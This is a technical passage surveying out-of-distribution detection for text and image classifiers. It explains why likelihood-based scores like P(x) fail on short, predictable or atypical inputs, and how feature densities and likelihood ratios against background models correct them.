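Liu and colleagues also tried a different kind of extra training, which uses a large collection of outlier images to push the energy of familiar images below one margin and that of the outliers above another. This reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%. However, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a binary classifier that separates the familiar images from the chosen outliers. The energy becomes an average of the two margins,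 weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. This energy can be excellent for detecting inputs similar to the outliers, but it does not estimate P(x).

### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues more broadly against detectors built on classifiers. Detectors that compute scores from the logits measure label uncertainty (doubt about which known label is correct) and use it as a substitute for OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution). This substitution leads to two kinds of error.

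First, a classifier can mistake ambiguous familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, show objects from several classes, and classifiers trained on it were less certain about these photographs than about the rest. When all the familiar test images were of this kind, logit-based scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A film review that praises the acting and condemns the plot could cause the same problem for a sentiment classifier.

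Second, a classifier can confidently assign a known label to an unfamiliar input. A small network, trained to distinguish cars from trucks, labelled pictures of dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. It had learned only what separates cars from trucks, and the dogs had enough of the features it used to identify trucks.

The language test used BART, a transformer, trained on MultiNLI. This dataset contains sentence pairs from genres ranging from fiction to transcribed conversation, labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. BART's accuracy on it was 96.3%. The unfamiliar inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are from image captions, and QNLI, which is derived from questions about Wikipedia. The test measured how well MSP, the largest logit, entropy and energy each detected these inputs. The paper's text reports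 an FPR95 above 0.95 on SNLI and above 0.92 on QNLI, but its table lists 0.950 to 0.957 for SNLI and 0.826 to 0.884 for QNLI.

The detectors did badly by either account. A score that ignored the text would also accept 95% of OOD inputs when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so the SNLI results are no better than chance at that threshold. Energy did not help on QNLI, where the table lists 0.883 for Energy and 0.826 for MSP. The practical harm probably differs between the two datasets. SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so BART may label many of the accepted pairs correctly. QNLI is a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and confidence in a MultiNLI label is little evidence either way.

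The paper also examines two common remedies. One is to measure uncertainty about the network's weights, for example by comparing several trained networks. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain unfamiliar. In an experiment with three image classes and a probabilistic last layer, more in-distribution training data made detection worse. The other remedy is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

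### Fitting a density to the network's features

The earlier layers of a discriminative network may still contain more useful information than its logits. Just before its last layer, the network represents a text as a vector of features, z. A detector can fit a density to the feature vectors of the training texts and flag a new text whose vector has a low density.

The best-known example uses the Mahalanobis distance. It models the vectors of each class c as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

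d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar vectors vary little. The method is a generative classifier applied to features. Because the classes share a covariance, log P(z|c) equals a constant minus half the squared distance to class c, so the nearest class gives z the highest probability. Expanding the square produces the term −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for every class. A detector needs this term, but Bayes' rule cancels it from the label probabilities, as it does c(x).

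The effect appears even with a single feature. Suppose the feature has means of −2 and 2 in two equally frequent classes, with a variance of 1 in each.

| Feature value | Probability of the top label | Squared distance to the nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 8 | more than 0.9999 | 36 |

MSP gives the highest out-of-distribution score to the value 0, which lies between the classes, while the Mahalanobis distance gives its highest score to 8, where the classifier assigns one class a probability close to 1.

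A density over features can only detect differences that the features preserve. In another experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Even when the features differ, the relevant directions may be hard to find. Using the OOD images to select them raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis detection on ImageNet by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset worked poorly for others.

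#### Intrinsic Likelihood

Burapacheep and Li sought a feature density that the classifier's own logits would express. Their Intrinsic Likelihood score rescales every feature vector to length one, which places it on the surface of a sphere. It then assumes that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere whose density is proportional to exp(μ_c · z / τ). Here μ_c is the centre of the class and τ controls the spread. With equally frequent classes, the score is

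S(z) = τ log Σ exp(μ_c · z / τ) = τ log P(z) + constant.

This has the form of negative energy, but under the stated assumption it is also a true log-density of the features. That interpretation depends largely on the assumption, because the training loss still depends only on the label probabilities. Suppose the features lie on a circle and the two class centres are at 45 degrees and −45 degrees. Moving the centres to 135 and −135 degrees changes no label probability, since only the vertical position of z affects the choice between the classes, but it moves the region of high density to the opposite side of the circle. Burapacheep and Li keep the centres near the data by updating each one as a running average of the training features.

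The tests of this score used only images. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its average FPR95 on three clearly different datasets was 15.3%, compared with 38.4% for energy, 51.5% for MSP and 62.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. On a harder set of images that resemble ImageNet, its FPR95 was 48.2%, compared with 56.9% for MSP. Some of the gain may come from the training, since the networks used for energy and MSP were trained with the ordinary classification loss. CIDER, which trains on a sphere in a similar way but scores inputs by their nearest neighbours, had an average FPR95 of 24.2% on the three clearly different datasets.

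#### Token features and AP-OOD

A transformer produces a feature vector for every token, so a detector that needs one vector per text must combine them. Detectors usually average them, but *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide an anomaly. For example, every familiar text might have one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text then average to about (0, 0), even though no unfamiliar token resembles a familiar one.

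AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages. It learns from familiar text which tokens to emphasise in each average, then measures how far these averages lie from the corresponding ones over the whole training set. With equal weights and enough averages, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

With a model that summarises BBC news articles, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% over four unfamiliar sources, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method. The improvement was much smaller on English-to-French translation, from 77.1% to 70.4%. In the abstract of the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Hofmann and colleagues instead report reductions from 27.8% to 5.9% for summarisation and from 75.2% to 68.1% for translation.

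Summarization and translation are not classification tasks. The study's only classifier identified machines from sound recordings, and AP-OOD reduced its FPR95 on unfamiliar machines from 36.4% with MSP to 22.4%. The perplexity scores in the text experiments measure how predictable the generated summary or translation is given the input. This differs from a text classifier's marginal likelihood, P(x), so AP-OOD's advantage over perplexity is not evidence against P(x).

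#### ReSCOPED and pretrained features

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use no classifier. They take features from pretrained models, which they do not fine-tune, and compare two detectors that use no labels. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, with a single Gaussian fitted to the features of all familiar texts. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features to estimate how their density changes from point to point.

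ReSCOPED divides the squared length of the gradient of the log-density by a measure of its curvature. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared length of the gradient at z equals the squared length of z, which is usually close to d, and the curvature is exactly d. Typical points therefore have a ratio near 1, while the centre has a ratio of 0 even though its density is highest. The typical ratio can differ for real features, so ReSCOPED learns the usual range from familiar texts and flags texts whose ratios are rare among them.

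Both text benchmarks come from classification tasks. CLINC150 contains requests to an assistant, including some outside its 150 intents. The other benchmark compares film-review sentences from SST with text from other sources. The table gives the AUROC with features from BERT, a masked language model from 2018, and from Qwen3-4B, a much larger and newer language model.

| Features and detector | CLINC150 | SST |
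|---|---|---|
| BERT, Mahalanobis | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| BERT, ReSCOPED | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-4B, Mahalanobis | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED | 0.900 | 0.949 |

With BERT, the better detector depended on the dataset. With Qwen3-4B, the two performed almost equally, and on CLINC150 both did better than the best fine-tuned BERT system in the comparison, which scored 0.821. On SST, the fine-tuned system still did better, scoring 0.981. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the quality of the features matters more than the choice of detector once the pretrained model is large enough. Both detectors average the token features and still performed well on these benchmarks. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds per request on a consumer graphics card, so an assistant could use it to decline a request before generating an answer.

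These results support using feature densities on text, but they do not show that discriminative training preserves the information the detectors need. Qwen3-4B learned its features by predicting tokens, which is generative training, and neither detector used a classifier trained on the intent or sentiment labels. Fine-tuning such a model to predict labels could discard some of the differences that the detectors rely on. The fine-tuned BERT systems do not test this possibility, because their fine-tuning used no intent or sentiment labels.

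## Why can unfamiliar text receive a high P(x)?

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, an image model that computes exact densities, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, in bits per dimension. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. A detector that flagged low densities would have accepted the house numbers, and most of the images it flagged would have been from CIFAR-10.

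The same result appeared with other models and datasets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. Averaging the likelihoods of five models did not help. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones much as a language model predicts tokens, also assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

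Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Reducing the variance by making the images greyer raised their likelihood further, and images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect can be reproduced with one normally distributed feature. If familiar values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, then flagging low densities gives an AUROC of 0.30, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

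Text has no pixel variance, but it can be short, plain or repetitive, and each of these can raise P(x).

### Length

A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a familiar 300-token forum post averages 3 nats per token and an unfamiliar 20-token sentence averages 5. Their log-probabilities are −900 and −100, so the sentence is e⁸⁰⁰ times more probable even though its tokens are harder to predict. Averaging surprisal per token corrects the ranking, with perplexities of 20 for the post and 148 for the sentence.

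Averaging can hide a short unfamiliar passage in a long text. If someone pastes the unfamiliar sentence into a 280-token familiar post, the average surprisal rises only from 3 to 3.13 nats. Averages are also noisier for short texts. Suppose that familiar tokens have a mean surprisal of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, that they vary independently, and that the detector flags averages above 4. It would wrongly flag about 7% of familiar 20-token texts but almost no familiar 300-token ones. Separate thresholds for short and long texts would even out the false-alarm rates, but the detector would still miss the pasted sentence.

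A further loss arises because some positions in a text are much easier to predict than others. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, measured this loss in the related task of telling human writing from machine writing. They scored the first 200 tokens of each text with OPT-125M, a small language model, using a fixed length so that length could not affect the comparison. They divided the token positions into 50 groups according to the model's hidden state. In the largest group, the average log-probability was −1.78 for human text and −1.18 for text by GPT-5.4. In another group the order was reversed, with −4.13 for human text and −4.65 for GPT-5.4. Over all positions the two sources differed by only 0.17 nats, far less than one group differed from another. A text's average depends heavily on which kinds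 of position it contains, which can hide a difference that is clear within each group. Kempton and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup weakens or reverses in the total.

Their correction trains small networks to predict the token scores expected at each position in human text and in machine text, then adds up the resulting log-likelihood ratios. On GPT-5.4 text, it raised the AUROC of average surprisal from 0.562 to 0.918. But the networks need examples of machine text, and an OOD detector usually has no examples of what it must detect. Without them, a detector can still subtract the surprisal expected at each position under the language model itself. One such score raised AUROC from 0.631 to 0.800 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 text, but only from 0.562 to 0.628 on GPT-5.4 text. Familiar data alone can therefore recover part of what averaging loses,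 but how much depends on the source of the unfamiliar text.

### Common words and predictable patterns

Even at equal length, an unfamiliar text can be easier to predict than a familiar one. For text from any source q, the average surprisal under a model p is

average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The average surprisal of text from a source q under a model p is H(q) + KL(q‖p). The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model of the source. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the extra surprisal from using p instead. Unfamiliarity affects only the divergence. If familiar text averages 3 nats per token, an unfamiliar source with an entropy of 1.5 and a divergence of 1 averages 2.5, so it looks more familiar than the training data.

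An unfamiliar request to a voice assistant can easily receive a higher P(x) than a familiar one. A familiar request to rate a book contains a title, which no model can predict well. Suppose the request has eight tokens, five at 1 nat and three title tokens at 9 nats, for an average of 4. The unfamiliar request "can you tell me how to make coffee" also has eight words. If the first seven average 1.5 nats and "coffee" is at 9, the overall average is about 2.4. Most of these words are common in familiar requests too, and the one word that marks the request as unfamiliar has little effect on the average. Kempton and colleagues note a similar difference between genres, since the next word of a poem is inherently harder to predict than the next word of a chemistry textbook.

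The effect can be large for machine-written text. It comes from a different source than human text, but chat models tend to choose words that are also likely under other language models. Average log-probability under OPT-125M identified GPT-3.5's text with an AUROC of 0.85 when *high* probability was the warning sign, whereas flagging low probability would have scored 0.15. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) likewise found lower perplexity in the output of modern language models than in human text, and an AUROC of about 0.91 when low perplexity was the warning sign. These experiments compare kinds of author rather than classes of a text classifier, but they establish that a shift in source can reverse the ranking by P(x) in text as well as in images.

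One way to discount common words is to divide each token's probability in context by its probability at the start of a text, where there is no context. This ratio is near one for a word that is likely everywhere and much higher for a word that the context makes likely. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio as one of its features, because the raw log-probability can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label. Likelihood ratios between two models apply a similar correction to the whole text.

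Repetition also distorts the score. A neural language model can usually predict a phrase better after seeing it once, so repetitive text tends to have a low average surprisal, which is a problem for some of the datasets used to test detectors. Naive Bayes instead ignores the preceding words and counts every repetition as new evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) proposes that such double counting overstates the evidence about authorship in long or repetitive texts. In a generative classifier, a single repeated word could make one class look far more probable than the others.

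### Probable texts and typical texts

A model can give a text a high probability and still almost never produce anything like it. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but it occurs only once in about 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are so many of these that together they account for 13% of all outcomes. A run of 100 heads would therefore be suspicious, even though it is the most probable sequence.

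Information theory calls the outcomes that a distribution normally produces its typical set. For N independent draws, it contains the sequences whose average surprisal lies within a small distance ε of the entropy H:

|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε.

A region can have a high probability density and still contain almost no samples. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie far from it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that the same thing happened with a model trained on CIFAR-10 images. The model gave images of house numbers a higher density than its training data, but its samples never looked like house numbers.

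They propose flagging scores that are too high as well as too low. Their test measures the distance between the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of new inputs and the average for the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out familiar data and recording how far the batch averages usually fall from the training average. The test worked on several of the image pairs where plain likelihood had failed, but its results for the same pair could vary drastically between generative models. It also cannot detect an unfamiliar source whose likelihoods fall in the normal range. For example, if familiar texts average 3 nats per token, the test can catch monotonous text at 1 nat and strange text at 5, but it will accept unfamiliar text at 3.

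*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that whether an input is typical depends on the property measured. For example, almost all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from its centre, so the centre is extremely atypical if we measure distance from it. But the centre is typical if we measure the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for almost every sample. The definition above uses log-probability, and unfamiliar inputs may not differ from familiar ones in that property.

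Log-probability is at least a natural choice for text. *When Less is More* (2026) sorted the tokens of each text into ten groups by a language model's expected surprisal, then compared each group's average expected surprisal with its average actual surprisal. In human-written text, actual surprisal rose almost one-for-one with expected surprisal (slope 0.971). Unusually low surprisal at a position where the model is uncertain is therefore informative. However, the calculation first subtracted each text's overall average, so the slope does not establish that whole texts stay close to their expected surprisal, which a two-sided test on P(x) requires.

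### P(x) is not the probability that a text is unfamiliar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a more basic objection. The P(x) of a generative classifier describes familiar text only, so it is really P(x|ID). A detector needs P(OOD|x), the probability that a given text is unfamiliar. If a share π of all texts is unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD | x) = π r / (π r + 1 − π), where r = P(x | OOD) / P(x | ID).

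The probability that a request is unfamiliar rises with r, which is the request's probability among unfamiliar requests divided by its probability among familiar ones, P(x|ID). Suppose that 1% of requests are unfamiliar. If a request has a probability of 10⁻⁹ among familiar requests and 10⁻¹² among unfamiliar ones, r is 0.001 and the request is almost certainly familiar. If another request has a probability of 10⁻⁶ among familiar requests and 10⁻⁴ among unfamiliar ones, r is 100 and the chance that it is unfamiliar is about 50%, even though its P(x) is a thousand times higher than the first request's.

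The paper illustrates the objection with two normal distributions. Familiar values come from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar values from N(2, 1), where the numbers in brackets are the mean and variance. The ratio is

r = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2),

so the best detector simply flags large values of x. A detector that flags low density treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, because both have a density of 0.054 under N(0, 1). But r is 7.4 at x = 2 and only 0.0025 at x = −2.

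The cost of this mistake can be calculated exactly. Draw an unfamiliar value O and a familiar value I. The ratio ranks them correctly when O − I is positive. This difference has mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is

Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The density ranks them correctly when |O| > |I|, which happens when O − I and O + I have the same sign. The sum has the same distribution as the difference and is independent of it. The AUROC is therefore

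0.921² + (1 − 0.921)² ≈ 0.855.

The loss occurs even though the density model is perfect, and a worse model can remove it. If the detector incorrectly models familiar values as N(−2, 1), nearly all its inputs lie to the right of the model's mean, so low density again means large x and the AUROC rises to 0.921. Moving the mean further left worsens the model's fit to familiar data without harming detection.

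The same conflict occurred in the experiment with Gaussian models of image features, where a poorer estimate of the covariance improved detection. The paper reports another case with RealNVP, an image model related to Glow. Versions of different sizes were trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested on how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The versions that fitted the faces worst also detected badly, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse. An engineer therefore cannot choose a detector only by its perplexity on held-out familiar text, although a very poor language model is also unlikely to be a good detector.

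### Do the objections hold for token sequences?

A density depends on the scale of measurement. For example, suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. In minutes, the density is 0.90 at 0.1 minutes and 0.37 at 1 minute, so the longer wait looks more unusual. In log-minutes, the densities are 0.09 and 0.37, so the shorter wait looks more unusual. Changing the scale multiplies the density by a factor that varies from point to point. The ratio r does not change, because the same factor appears in its numerator and denominator.

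Token sequences are discrete, so they have probabilities rather than densities. Relabeling them does not change those probabilities, and therefore this problem does not arise in the same form, although two related problems remain.

A text's average surprisal per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose text A has a total surprisal of 24 nats and text B has 20. One tokeniser splits A into four tokens and B into five, giving averages of 6 and 4 nats per token. Another splits A into eight tokens and B into five. If the totals stay the same, the averages become 3 and 4, and B is now the more suspicious text. Tokenisers often break rare words into several pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to predict, so averaging may dilute the surprisal of the words that mark a text as unfamiliar. Dividing by the number of characters would avoid this dependence,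 though a model trained with a different tokeniser would still assign somewhat different totals. A string can also have several valid tokenisations, and a program that scores only the standard one leaves out the probability of the rest.

The other problem is deciding which differences between texts should count. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a training set of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. These probabilities are accurate, but they don't help detect other species. Similarly, weather requests can name thousands of towns, while requests to stop the music come in a few standard forms. Each weather request is therefore much less probable, though an engineer would consider both kinds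 equally familiar. Averaging over tokens reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

The ratio objection applies fully to text because its derivation uses only Bayes' rule. The tendency to assign higher probabilities to predictable inputs also applies to text. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, as a language model does to tokens, and it still assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers.

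### Two defences of likelihood

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) answer the ratio objection with a case where likelihood is the best possible score. If P(x|OOD) is a constant c everywhere, then r = c / P(x|ID), so ranking inputs by low likelihood is the same as ranking them by r, and no other score can have a higher AUROC. They present a uniform distribution as a reasonable assumption when we know nothing about where unfamiliar inputs will appear.

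If unfamiliar text were distributed uniformly over all 20-token sequences, almost all of it would be random strings of tokens. P(x) is the ideal score for separating familiar requests from such gibberish, but the unfamiliar requests people send are mostly grammatical and share many words with familiar ones. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation of the inputs could always make the unfamiliar data uniform, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

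The other defence is that the earlier failures came from using raw pixels, and that likelihood should instead be computed on a neural network's features, where images with similar content tend to lie close together. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained diffusion models to estimate likelihood both ways. The model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs, as Glow had, but the model trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier gave them a lower one.

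On a larger test with ImageNet as the familiar data, likelihood computed on the features of a vision transformer had an average AUROC of 0.952 over four unfamiliar datasets. Using the classifier's labels as well raised it to 0.964, compared with 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.894 for MSP on the same network. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score. With two networks trained without labels, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.932 on features from DINOv2 but only 0.638 on features from MAE.

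Järve and colleagues had mixed results with the same approach. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, likelihood on features reached 0.873 on similar datasets and 0.917 on clearly different ones, close to the best competing methods. With 200 ImageNet classes, it fell to 0.522 and 0.638, and a single Gaussian did better, at 0.709 and 0.772. They suspect the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for so many classes.

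The two studies also give mixed evidence on whether better density models detect worse. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features and found that it detected better when it fit the familiar data more closely. Gaussian models showed the opposite pattern, but on features from a different network. Whether a better fit helps therefore seems to depend on the features and the unfamiliar data, and a test on one combination is a poor guide to another.

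Both defences are based on experiments with images. Barkley and colleagues' results with features from Qwen3-4B suggest that the approach can also work for text. But a density over features is not the P(x) that a generative classifier computes from its token probabilities. It requires an additional model, and because features are continuous, its values depend on the scale of measurement, unlike token probabilities.

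## How does comparing P(x) with a second model correct it?

The probability that a text is out-of-distribution (OOD) rather than in-distribution (ID) depends on the ratio r = P(x|OOD) / P(x|ID). P(x) estimates only the denominator, but a second model, of text in general, can approximate the numerator. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that the ratio is the correct score, with P(x) as a special case, and not just a fix for a flawed one.

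### Why the best test is a ratio

Their argument relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two explanations of the same data. Suppose a detector may wrongly flag 5% of familiar texts. According to the lemma, the detector that catches the most unfamiliar texts at that false alarm rate flags every text whose r is at least some threshold λ.

The proof is short. Call this detector A, and let B be any other detector with the same false alarm rate. Texts that both of them flag make no difference to the comparison. Among familiar texts, those that only A flags are exactly as probable as those that only B flags, because the false alarm rates are equal. Every text that only A flags has an r of at least λ, and every text that only B flags has an r below λ. Hence

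P(only A flags | OOD) ≥ λ P(only A flags | ID) = λ P(only B flags | ID) ≥ P(only B flags | OOD),

and A catches at least as many unfamiliar texts as B. Since this holds at every false alarm rate, no score can have a higher AUROC than r.

Raw P(x) matches this test when P(x|OOD) is constant, as it is in Järve and colleagues' defence of likelihood. Bishop suggested such a constant in 1994 to express the idea that novel data could appear anywhere. In *FLatS*, Lin and Gu (2023) show that raw P(x) can fail badly when unfamiliar values cluster in the middle of the familiar ones. If the unfamiliar values have a variance of 0.01 and the familiar ones a variance of 1, the value with the highest familiar density has ten times that density among unfamiliar values.

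For text, a constant also treats a one-word request and a 300-token forum post as equally probable among unfamiliar texts. Even a model that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be more realistic, because each extra token would make a text 50,000 times less probable. Dividing P(x) by that model's probability would add 10.8 nats to the score for every token, while ordinary prose loses only about 3 nats per token under a good language model. Long familiar posts would therefore no longer look suspicious, but long unfamiliar ones would also go undetected.

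Since nobody knows P(x|OOD), detectors replace it with a background model, P_bg(x). Studies of text usually put the familiar model on top and take logarithms:

log-ratio = log P(x) − log P_bg(x).

A low log-ratio marks a suspicious text. The background model may safely cover familiar text as well. If a share π of general text is familiar, then P_bg(x) = π P(x|ID) + (1 − π) P(x|OOD), and dividing by P(x|ID) gives

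P_bg(x) / P(x|ID) = π + (1 − π) r.

This rises with r, so it ranks the texts in the same order. A good model of all the text users might send would therefore do as well as a model of unfamiliar text alone.

Zhang and Wischik show that several existing detectors have the form of a ratio. One compares an image's likelihood with the number of bits a standard compression program needs to store the image. They also rewrite the entropy of a classifier's label probabilities as a ratio, by assuming that unfamiliar inputs come from a distribution proportional to exp(entropy) × P(x|ID). But almost any score s(x) can be rewritten this way, with exp(s(x)) in place of exp(entropy), so the rewriting is no evidence that a score works. Whether it works depends on whether the assumed distribution resembles the unfamiliar texts the detector actually receives.

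### What cancels, and under which assumption

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached the ratio by another route. They divide an input into a background part x_B, which follows the general statistics of the data, and a semantic part x_S, which holds the patterns specific to familiar data. In text, these would roughly be the frequent function words and the content words. If the two parts are independent, P(x) = P(x_B) P(x_S), and the log-ratio splits in two:

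log P(x) − log P_bg(x) = log [P(x_B) / P_bg(x_B)] + log [P(x_S) / P_bg(x_S)].

When both models give the background part the same probability, the first term is zero and only the semantic part affects the comparison. Ren and colleagues also assume that the background model spreads its probability more evenly over the semantic part, since otherwise the second term would be zero too.

Independence between content words and function words is doubtful in prose, where "book a table" and "read a book" need different function words around them. The background terms can still cancel without independence, because the chain rule always gives P(x) = P(x_B) P(x_S | x_B). This leaves a ratio for the content words given the function words, which is harder to interpret but still usable. The cancellation requires both models to assign the same probability to the background, and they will do so only approximately.

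#### The test on bacterial DNA

Biologists discover new classes of bacteria every year, and a DNA classifier assigns each of them to a class it was trained on. To test whether such inputs can be detected, Ren and colleagues treated ten classes known by 2011 as familiar, tuned their method on 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested it on 60 discovered later. Each input was a DNA fragment of 250 letters. P(x) from an LSTM that predicted the letters one by one detected the new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626.

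The cause was largely GC content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A model that uses only letter frequencies can reproduce the effect. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 each to G and C and 0.2 each to A and T, a fragment with 70% GC has a log-probability about 10.1 nats higher than one with 60%, regardless of letter order.

To remove this effect, Ren and colleagues trained a second LSTM of the same design on familiar DNA with random mutations. Each letter had a fixed chance, usually 10% to 20%, of changing into one of the other three. The mutations break up longer patterns but mostly preserve the letter frequencies. In the simple model, using a background with 10% of the letters mutated would reduce the gap from 10.1 nats to about 1.4.

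With mutations alone, the log-ratio had an AUROC of 0.732. Penalizing large weights in the background model raised it to 0.755, compared with 0.634 for MSP and 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. A classifier trained to tell real fragments from mutated ones reached only 0.635, so the mutated data helped far more in training a density model than as negative examples for a classifier. The correction was still partial, with a false positive rate of 47% at a true positive rate of 80%. The tuning also relied on bacteria already marked as unfamiliar, although Ren and colleagues report that simulated examples can replace them.

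The same method worked much better on images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931 when the out-of-distribution inputs were images of house numbers.

### A background model for text

Gangal and colleagues adapted the method to dialogue requests by replacing words instead of mutating letters. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Go through the training requests and select each word for replacement with probability 0.5.
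2. Draw the replacement from one of three distributions. Uniform makes every word in the vocabulary equally likely, unigram makes each word as likely as it is frequent, and square-root unigram uses the square root of the frequency.
3. Train a small language model on the damaged requests, an LSTM with one layer and 64 to 256 numbers in its hidden state. It uses no labels.
4. Subtract its log-probability for a new request from that of the familiar model, which can be a plain language model or the sum over classes from a generative classifier.

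They also tried replacement rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.5 worked best. At that rate, an eight-word request stays unchanged once in 256 times, and a pair of neighbouring words a quarter of the time. The background model can therefore learn which words are common and a little about which words go together, but hardly anything about whole requests.

The replacement distribution affects how much the ratio penalises rare words, as opposed to words that don't fit their context. A word with frequency f in the original requests has frequency 0.5f + 0.5N in the damaged ones, where N is its probability as a replacement. Under the unigram distribution, N equals f, so the word's frequency does not change. The ratio then does not penalise words for being rare, and depends on how well each word fits its context. Under the uniform distribution, with a vocabulary of 11,500 words, a word that makes up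 one in 100,000 words of the original text becomes about five times as frequent. This change in frequency alone lowers the log-ratio by 1.6 nats, while the change for a very common word raises it by 0.7. The uniform distribution therefore helps to catch requests with unusual vocabulary, but it also penalises a familiar request that contains a rare book title. The square-root distribution is a compromise between the two.

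#### Two requests compared

The request to rate a book and the question "can you tell me how to make coffee" illustrate the correction. Both have eight words, and the familiar model assigns the coffee question a higher probability. The background values in this example are invented.

| Natural log-probability | Rate a book (familiar) | Make coffee (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar model, ordinary words | 5 × −1 = −5 | 7 × −1.5 = −10.5 |
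| Familiar model, title or "coffee" | 3 × −9 = −27 | −9 |
| Familiar model, total | −32 | −19.5 |
| Background model, ordinary words | 5 × −3 = −15 | 7 × −2.5 = −17.5 |
| Background model, title or "coffee" | 3 × −9 = −27 | −7 |
| Background model, total | −42 | −24.5 |
| Log-ratio | 10 | 5 |

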